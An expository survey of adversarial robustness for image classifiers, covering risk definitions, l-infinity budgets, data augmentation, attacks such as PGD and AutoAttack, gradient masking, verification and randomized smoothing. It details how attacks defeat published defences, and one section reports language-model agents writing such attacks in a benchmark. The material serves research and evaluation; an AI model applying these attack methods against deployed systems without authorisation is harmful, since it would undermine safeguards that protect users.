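# Worst-case l-infinity robustness as a measure of risk for classifiers trained with data augmentation

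## Adversarial risk, the l-infinity ball and data augmentation

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a carefully chosen change, too slight for a person to notice, can make these networks return a wrong label. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. They usually measure a classifier's resistance to them with a worst-case test in which every pixel's value may change by up to a small fixed amount. Data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the training images, makes classifiers more accurate on ordinary images. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes them more resistant to adversarial examples, and about how well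 the worst-case test measures the risks of using a classifier in practice.

### Three ways to be wrong

Let X be an image drawn at random from the source that the classifier will face, l(X) its true label, and f(X) the label that the classifier returns. The misclassification risk is

P( f(X) ≠ l(X) ).

The error rate on a held-out test set estimates this probability, and clean accuracy is 100% minus that error rate.

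Adversarial risk widens the event. Write B(X, ε) for the set of all images within distance ε of X, the "ball" around X. The usual formula, as *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) gives it, is

P( some x in B(X, ε) has f(x) ≠ l(X) ).

An image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels any point in the ball, even if it labels X correctly. At ε = 0 the ball contains only X, so the adversarial risk equals the misclassification risk. The adversarial risk never decreases as ε grows.

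Prediction-change risk leaves the true label out:

P( some x in B(X, ε) has f(x) ≠ f(X) ).

Prediction-change risk measures instability. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, and some nearby x changes its prediction for 40 of those 90 and for 6 of the 10 errors. Its prediction-change risk is then 46%. Its adversarial risk is 50%, because all 10 errors count without needing a perturbation. The four-point difference comes from the 4 misclassified images whose prediction no nearby x changes. Such images always account for the whole difference, so adversarial risk is never lower than prediction-change risk. A stable classifier can still be inaccurate. One that answers "cat" to everything has a prediction-change risk of zero and, on ten equally common classes, an adversarial risk of 90%.

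Both formulas assume that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. Adversarial risk compares f(x), the prediction for the altered image, with l(X), the label of the original. If the alteration has turned a 3 into an 8, a classifier that answers "8" is right, but the formula still counts an error. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted existing definitions by what they compare f(x) with: the original prediction f(X), the original label l(X), or the true label l(x) of the altered input. Only the comparison with l(x) guarantees that every counted failure is a real mistake. The three definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original inputs and if nearby inputs share a true label, a condition they call "truth proximity".

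They compared the definitions on strings of bits, where the truth is a rule such as "bits 1, 2 and 3 are all one". Suppose a classifier has learned this rule, all strings are equally likely, and an attacker may flip one bit. Four of the eight settings of the three relevant bits (111, 110, 101 and 011) are one flip away from a different answer. Prediction-change risk and adversarial risk are therefore both 50%, even though the classifier never errs. Under the comparison with l(x), the risk is zero, as it should be.

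*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) raises the same objection, using two points that lie closer together than ε and have different true labels. Any classifier that labels both correctly must change its prediction somewhere between them, and the usual formula penalises it for doing so. The paper therefore adds a reference classifier, which for images is human vision. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if the reference classifier gives the original and altered images the same label, and f agreed with that label on the original. The paper also shows that the usual formula causes no problem when the probability of drawing an image that has a differently labelled point within ε is zero, where the labels come from the best possible classifier.

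*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) still found no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. In practice, image researchers compare the classifier's output on an altered image with l(X), the label of the original, because nobody has true labels for the altered images. This shortcut is reasonable as long as ε is small enough that the alteration doesn't change the true label.

### The ball and the customary budgets

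A ball needs a distance. The l-infinity norm of a perturbation δ is its largest entry in absolute value,

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|,

so a bound on it limits every pixel value separately and places no limit on how many of them change. The bound ε is the perturbation budget.

Most of the experiments use three public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 for validation, and researchers commonly shrink its images to 224 by 224 pixels.

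A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values in all. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, an attack may change every value by up to 8 units, independently of the others, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. An image with even one value changed by 9 units is outside the ball. The attack must also clip its result to the valid range, so a value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0. The ball is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and if every value in the original image is between 8 and 247, it contains 17 to the power of 3,072 different images, a number with 3,780 digits.

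Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the l-infinity norm to the field in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with an argument about the precision of image files. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that. Their ImageNet demonstration used perturbations of about this size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in near black and white, they allowed changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 because people can still read the digits. A bound of 8/255 is eight times the precision of the file, so only the claim that people still see the same object can justify it.

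Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They presented the l-infinity ball as a way to capture perceptual similarity and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research. They also noted an upper limit on the budget, since an attacker who can change each value by more than half its range can turn every image the same uniform grey. Their trained networks became standard targets for new attacks, which probably helped keep the 8/255 budget in use.

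Researchers took longer to settle on a budget for ImageNet. Early attempts used 16/255 with targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained against attacks that may produce any wrong label. Such attacks are harder to resist, which Shafahi and colleagues gave as the reason researchers typically choose smaller budgets for them. They tried budgets from 2/255 to 7/255. Even at 2/255, the attacks reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 76% to 0.04%.

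A few months later Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, reached 47% at 4/255, while every method they tested stayed below 8% at 16/255. They suspected that 16/255 was too large, because the changes were visible and parts of other objects seemed to appear in the pictures. Budgets still varied between papers. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) took 4/255 from the set-up of Shafahi and colleagues, and *Fast is better than free* (2020) reported its ImageNet results at 2/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, launched a public leaderboard with fixed budgets of 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. They took thresholds from the literature that should leave the true label unchanged, and described robustness to such small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

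These budgets reflect judgements about how visible the perturbations are and, on ImageNet, also the limits of existing defences. None of these papers derived its budget from measurements of actual attackers.

The choice of norm matters as much as the budget. RobustBench also ranks models under the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Neither this l2 ball nor the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5, about 127 units on the 0–255 scale, stays within the l2 limit but exceeds the l-infinity limit of 8 units.

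### Augmentation: changes drawn at random

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* models augmentation as a random function that takes the labelled training set and returns random labelled examples. The only condition is that any example that could occur in the original data can still occur after augmentation. In practice, the training program alters each image with a chosen probability before the network processes it.

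Classical augmentation flips the image left to right, crops it, rotates it slightly, or shifts its brightness, contrast and saturation. The label stays the same because someone who knows the task has judged that these changes do not affect it. Random crops and flips are so common that *PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) includes them in its "baseline". Baseline models have therefore often been trained with some augmentation.

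Cutout and Gaussian noise both alter an image but keep its label. Cutout blanks out a random patch, which Hendrycks and colleagues made half the image's width and height. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel value, drawn independently for each from a bell curve.

Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same ratio, so an image made from 70% cat and 30% dog is labelled "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". According to *mixup* (2017), the aim is a model that behaves linearly between training examples and has fewer erratic swings in its predictions away from them. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label by area, so if the dog patch covers a quarter of the picture, the label is a quarter dog.

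AugMix combines several randomly altered versions of the same image, with up to nine alterations in all. PixMix mixes the training image, over a random number of rounds, with altered copies of itself or with pictures that belong to no class. These pictures are fractals and "feature visualisations", which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular units of a network. The mixed image keeps the original's label.

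The last group adds new images from a generative model, a network trained to produce images resembling the training data. Some researchers use generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. Despite their name, GANs are unrelated to adversarial examples. Other researchers use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step.

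### Adversarial training: changes found by search

None of these methods consults the model when it picks a change. Adversarial training does, at every step. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, Y) ].

Here θ is the network's parameters, Y is the label of X, and L is the loss, which is large when the network does badly on an example. The inner maximum is an attack that searches the ball around each training image for the perturbation that increases the current network's loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. The harmful perturbations change as the network changes, so the search has to be repeated. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that training with a K-step attack takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as normal training.

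Goodfellow and colleagues saw adversarial training as related to data augmentation but different in purpose. Augmentation usually imitates changes that will occur in the test data, such as a shifted object. Adversarial perturbations rarely occur naturally, but they expose faults in the rule the network has learned. An early experiment of theirs on MNIST shows how much searching for harmful perturbations contributes. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the images perturbed by a simple one-step attack with a budget of 0.25. Adversarial training reduced this error rate to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The effects of independent random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out, whereas an attack pushes every pixel in the harmful direction.

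The one-step attack was weak, and attacks with several steps later fooled networks trained against it. Mądry and colleagues trained against a multi-step attack. Their CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues measured 95% clean accuracy and 0% under attack for a comparable network with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also used random crops and flips. Augmentation can thus be used alone or as part of adversarial training, and its effects may well differ between the two.

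### Two questions about one number

Published findings conflict on whether training with data augmentation lowers a model's adversarial risk. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) tabulates earlier results. For Mixup, it lists three papers that found improved resistance to attacks, one that found no effect, and one that found reduced resistance when Mixup was part of adversarial training. All of these papers also used classical augmentation, so it is hard to isolate Mixup's contribution.

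Adversarial risk also differs from risk in the everyday sense. The risk of burglary, for example, depends on how often burglars try, how often they get in, and what they take. In adversarial risk, only the choice of image is random. The measure assumes that every image is attacked and that the attack succeeds whenever the ball contains a misclassified point, although, as Diochnos and colleagues remark, finding such a point may be computationally infeasible. It also counts all wrong labels equally, whether the classifier has confused two breeds of dog or missed a stop sign. For these reasons, adversarial risk can overstate the danger. It can also understate it, because it covers only attacks within the ball, and a real attacker can leave the ball by rotating the image or covering a corner of it. A training method could therefore reduce adversarial risk without making a deployed classifier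 any safer, or make the classifier safer with no change in adversarial risk.

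## Estimating worst-case risk with attacks and with proofs

No computer can check every image in a CIFAR-10 ball, so researchers use attacks to bound the adversarial risk from below and proofs to bound it from above. An attack searches the ball around a test image for a point that the classifier mislabels. Finding one shows that the image is a failure, but an attack can miss such points. The share of test images that are mislabeled already or successfully attacked is therefore a lower bound on the risk. A proof shows that the classifier labels every point in the ball around an image correctly. Images without a proof may still be safe, so their share is an upper bound.

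Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right. An attack finds harmful perturbations for 35 of the 90, and a verification program proves 40 of the others safe, leaving 15 undecided. The adversarial risk on the 100 images is then at least 45% and at most 60%. Robust accuracy is between 40%, the lower bound from the proofs, and 55%, the upper bound from the attack.

Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. RobustBench uses only attacks because they usually give bounds much closer to the true value than proofs do.

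### From FGSM to PGD

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For CIFAR-10 this is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for value i. Each δᵢ may be anything from −ε to ε, so the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, uses exactly this perturbation:

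x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

With a budget of 8/255, a positive gradient changes a pixel value of 120 to 128, and a negative one changes it to 112. A gradient of 0.7 moves the value by the same amount as a gradient of 0.003.

FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear. In a real network the gradient changes inside the ball, so a single jump of 8 units in every value can overshoot. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

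1. Start at a random point in the ball, by adding to each value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a fixed step η in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the ball: replace any value outside its allowed range with the nearest allowed value.

The attack repeats steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. Writing P for the projection, each round computes

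x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ).

In the earlier example, the pixel value is 120, and here ε is 8 units and η is 2. The random start adds 5, giving 125. The gradient is positive, so the first step raises the value to 127. The next step would raise it to 129, but the projection brings it back to 128. By now the other values have changed too, and the gradient for this one turns negative, so the value falls to 126 and then 124. FGSM would have computed the gradient only once and moved the value to 128 or 112.

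Networks trained against FGSM show how badly a weak attack can underestimate worst-case risk. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one such network had 84.89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a failure known as "catastrophic overfitting". An attack with more steps can still underestimate the risk. A better-trained network in the same paper had 51.31% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

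### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients are useless, and they can be useless in a network that is easy to fool. The simplest case involves nothing more than the scale of the network's outputs. The last layer gives each class a score zᵢ, called a logit, and the network converts the logits to probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the image is

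∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i.

If the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by 200, the other probabilities are at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the number format that most networks use. The computer stores them as 0 and p_y as 1, so the whole gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Dividing all logits by 100 reduces the lead to 2 and restores the gradient without changing any predicted label.

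Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 network. Under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, the network kept 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. Their full set of attacks lowered its accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

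Gradients also vanish if a defence rounds the pixel values, because a tiny change to the input then usually changes nothing. Random layers make the gradient different each time the program computes it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner catalogued such cases in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, they broke seven defences from a single conference. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato and colleagues used attacks that need no gradients to bring the accuracy of several defences close to zero. They argue that developers who judge their models by a weak attack may reduce the measured risk while the adversarial risk stays high.

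Several checks can reveal masking. An attacker with full access to the network (a "white-box" attacker) should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs (a "black-box" attacker), so a black-box attack that does better is a warning sign. Accuracy should also fall to chance or below once the budget is large enough to turn every image grey. If it doesn't, the attack is flawed. Evaluators can also add attack steps until the result stops changing. The best-known checklist is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and others. According to the summary in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), its recommendations include using diverse attacks, confirming that they have converged, and running adaptive attacks.

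An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. If the defence uses rounding, the evaluator can run the real network to get its prediction but leave out the rounding when computing the gradient. If it uses random layers, the evaluator averages the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, and the robust accuracy of one randomised defence fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Evaluators have often broken published defences with this kind of work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Some of the developers had run adaptive attacks themselves, but these were too weak.

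Adversarial training has held up much better, but Talluri cites work showing that TRADES, a popular variant, masks gradients under some training settings.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench protocol

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two evaluators may get different results. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, is a fixed procedure that leaves the user nothing to tune. It combines four attacks:

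- APGD with cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best image found so far.
- APGD with a targeted loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It makes nine runs, each aiming at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
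- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack. It makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries to the network.

The scale-free loss is the "difference of logits ratio". In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

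For logits of 400, 200 and 100, with the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −200/300, or about −0.67. It has the same value for logits of 4, 2 and 1, so scaling up the logits no longer makes the gradient vanish.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network has classified correctly so far. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it was three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

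The results also show why one attack is not enough to estimate worst-case risk. One network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under targeted APGD. On another, FAB found no adversarial example for any correctly classified image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark in the field, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still names AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. To keep the test reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude three types of classifier: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Developers must describe their method in a public paper and supply the trained network, and the organisers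 run the evaluation. If another attack achieves a lower robust accuracy, RobustBench reports that figure in a separate column.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks. A network with a discontinuous output prompted this rule. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one and measured 7.40%, so AutoAttack's estimate was still at least 11 points too high.

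### How the settings change the score

A robust accuracy score means little without its budget ε, which usually affects it most. Croce and Hein measured 47.97% robust accuracy for the network JEM-10 at ε = 4/255 and 9.92% at ε = 8/255.

The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few steps, and that the best step size differs between networks. Changing the loss made a larger difference than changing the step-size rule. Averaged over 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.84% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the DLR loss, while APGD, which adapts its step size, left 54.00% and 48.53%.

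Random restarts do little to strengthen attacks on networks with useful gradients. Qin and colleagues reported 52.81% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network after PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack reached 52.84% with much less computation. On the network with the discontinuous output, however, restarts lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points from 18.5%.

Sampling error comes on top of all this, because the test images are only a sample of those the classifier could face. If the measured robust accuracy is p on n images, its standard error is

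√( p(1 − p) / n ).

A robust accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points when measured on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on 10,000. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors in each direction, so a measured 60% on 1,000 images is consistent with a true value from about 57% to 63%. Evaluators often use 1,000 images for ImageNet because strong attacks are slow.

Comparisons are more precise when two networks are tested on the same images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, only the first network is right on 35 and only the second is right on 25. The gap is one percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If each network were tested on its own sample of 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. Even with shared images, a one-point lead on 1,000 images is weak evidence that one training method is better.

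A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the error from a weak attack, which always makes the network look more robust than it is. The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and left out FAB, and its scores were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. The paper attributes the difference to borderline images that survived the lighter test. With 2,500 images the standard error is about one point, so the choice of images could also explain the difference.

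### Risk curves and minimum-norm attacks

Measuring the risk at several budgets gives a curve that rises from the misclassification risk towards 100%. Running AutoAttack separately at every budget would take a lot of compute. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier misclassify each image, so a single run gives the whole curve.

For example, suppose such an attack on five images finds distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 in units of 1/255, where 0 means that the classifier was wrong without any perturbation. At a budget of 4/255, the classifier fails on two of the five images, so the risk under attack is 40%. At 8/255, it fails on three, and the risk is 60%. The smallest perturbation that causes an error may be smaller than the one the attack found, so the measured curve is a lower bound on the risk.

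Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built sets of minimum-norm attacks for this purpose. The sets use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, with each forward or backward pass through the network counted as one query. A greedy algorithm built each set by repeatedly adding the attack that improved the curves most per query. The researchers chose the sets using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network.

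They argue against using a single budget because rankings can change along the curve. Each of the ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places as ε varied. In the clearest example, one network led another by 53.9% to 45.2% at the customary budget of 4/255 but fell behind at a larger one. However, this was the only pair in the l-infinity tests that changed order above the customary budget. Most of the other changes presumably came at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more. The ranking at 4/255 was therefore fairly accurate for larger perturbations, although results at that budget alone could not show how quickly each network's accuracy fell.

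Comparing curves also saves work, because extra queries can lower a network's measured robust accuracy but never raise it. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, the developer can reject the new network without further testing.

These attack sets all need gradients, so they would probably miss gradient masking of the kind that Square Attack can detect.

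### Have newer attacks lowered the scores?

For networks that AutoAttack handles well, later attacks have changed the l-infinity estimates very little. Scionis and colleagues compared their largest attack sets with AutoAttack on all 30 networks at the customary budgets. In the l-infinity norm, their sets never lowered AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy by more than half a point, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average on the 13 networks held back for testing. In the l2 norm, their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, by 1.5 points on average. The l-infinity estimates seem close to the limit of what gradient attacks can find, probably because researchers have worked on that norm the most.

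Earlier evidence supports this. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, an additional attack had lowered the scores of the three leading CIFAR-10 networks by 0.01 to 0.06 points. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked combination with one that an algorithm assembles from the same components. Talluri cites a bigger challenge to AutoAttack, an attack called Margin Decomposition, which beat it on 16 of 20 defences. Margin Decomposition targets networks in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes attacks in a poor direction. Agreement between similar attacks is therefore good evidence about a network only if they don't share a weakness.

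AI systems can now write attacks too. AutoAdvExBench gives a language-model agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images, which the agent must perturb within the budget. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from research code and 24 that their creators rewrote as teaching exercises. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. In March 2025, the best agent on research code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 implementations. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises.

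The agents worked in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and had a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. It never found a remedy when masked gradients pointed in useless directions. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined several agents and broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Newer models would very likely do better.

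These results do not justify lowering the published scores of adversarially trained networks. The benchmark's designers deliberately included only a few versions of adversarial training, and human researchers had already broken several of the other defences. The agents could, however, reduce the human labour needed for adaptive attacks, which until now have required an expert for each defence.

### Proofs by intervals and by exhaustive search

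A proof has to cover every image in the ball at once. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each pixel value with the range it may take, then calculating the range of every later quantity in the network.

Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its smallest possible value is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and its largest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU, which leaves a range from 0 to 0.9. The program keeps computing ranges like this until it reaches the logits. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is higher than the highest possible logit of every other class, the network labels every image in the ball correctly.

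Interval arithmetic is fast, but the ranges it computes can be wider than the true ones. Suppose a unit's output has a range 0.9 wide, and a later layer subtracts that output from itself. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.9 to 0.9 because it treats the two copies as independent. These errors build up from layer to layer, and in an ordinarily trained network the ranges soon become too wide to prove robustness. Developers therefore usually include the interval calculation in training, so that the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow.

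Exact verification avoids the looseness by considering cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which happens at every unit, the network is a linear function that a solver can handle. With 50 undecided units there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a thousand trillion. Solvers can rule out many of them together, but the method still fails on large networks.

On small problems, the two bounds can be very close. Croce and Hein tested a classifier for MNIST digits that was trained for provable robustness at a budget of 0.3. Its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% according to the proofs and at most 93.96% according to AutoAttack, so its adversarial risk on the test set is between 6.04% and 6.68%. This certainty depends on correct software, though, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

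### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for large networks because it treats them as black boxes. It is also where data augmentation supports a mathematical guarantee. Starting from a base classifier f, it defines a new classifier g that returns the class f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + noise) = c ).

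The noise added to each pixel value has standard deviation σ. In practice, the program classifies many noisy copies of the image and chooses the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved how far the winning class is safe. If f chooses it with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no perturbation with an l2 norm below

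R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the label that g returns. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can change only so much. In the worst case, a shift of r reduces the winner's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5.

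The program estimates p from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The number of votes also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.99993. For σ = 0.25, the radius is therefore at most about 0.95, however stable the network is.

An ordinarily trained network classifies images badly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, or about 64 units on the 0–255 scale, so its votes are split and the radius is small or zero. Gaussian augmentation helps by training the network on the same kind of noise, which makes the votes more consistent. The guarantee applies only to g, the vote over noisy copies, so a developer who trains with Gaussian noise but then uses the network f in the normal way has no certificate.

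The guarantee is also in the wrong norm for an l-infinity test. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by ε has an l2 norm of ε√3072, or about 55.4ε. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees only

0.5 / √3072 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255

in the l-infinity norm. To cover the whole ball at 8/255, the certificate needs an l2 radius of about 1.74. Larger images make the conversion worse. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a radius of 0.5 guarantees only 0.33/255.

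*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports certified results for CIFAR-10. Plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 43.4% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and none at 1.0. The paper's method, HyCAS, also limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change and adds noise inside the network. It certified 56.7% at 0.5. With σ = 0.50, it certified 23.4% at 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0. The radius needed to cover l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 lies between 1.5 and 2.0.

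| Test | Robust accuracy under attack (at most) | Certified accuracy (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.3 | 93.96% (Croce and Hein) | 93.32%, same network |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 77.1% (Scionis and colleagues) | 56.7%, different network (Dhar and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 67.8% (Scionis and colleagues) | 12.5–23.4%, different network, converted from l2 (Dhar and colleagues) |

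The attack figures for CIFAR-10 are the highest AutoAttack results among the 20 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested. Only the MNIST row gives lower and upper bounds on the risk of a single network. The CIFAR-10 rows compare networks built for different purposes, which explains part of the gap, and the conversion from l2 widens the gap in the last row. Certificates designed for the l-infinity norm avoid the loss from this conversion.

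## What theory says augmentation can do against worst-case perturbations

Without smoothing, training on Gaussian noise guarantees nothing, and a linear classifier shows why. It computes a score

s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

and returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose that each of its 3,072 weights is +1 or −1, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that ε = 8/255. To lower the score, an attacker moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight. Leaving aside the limits of the pixel range, the score falls by

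ε · Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 3,072 ≈ 96.

The sum Σ|wᵢ| is the l1 norm of the weights. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the standard deviation of the score's shift is ε√3072, or about 1.7. The attack therefore shifts the score about 55 (√3072) times as far as this random noise typically does.

If an image has a score of 10 and its correct label needs a positive score, the attack lowers the score to −86. A change of 0.83/255 per value would be enough to bring it to zero. Random noise would have to lower the score by almost six standard deviations to do the same, which happens about four times in a billion. A program that makes 200 passes over 50,000 such images draws 10 million noisy copies, and the chance that the classifier mislabels any of them is only about 4%, although its adversarial risk on these images is 100%.

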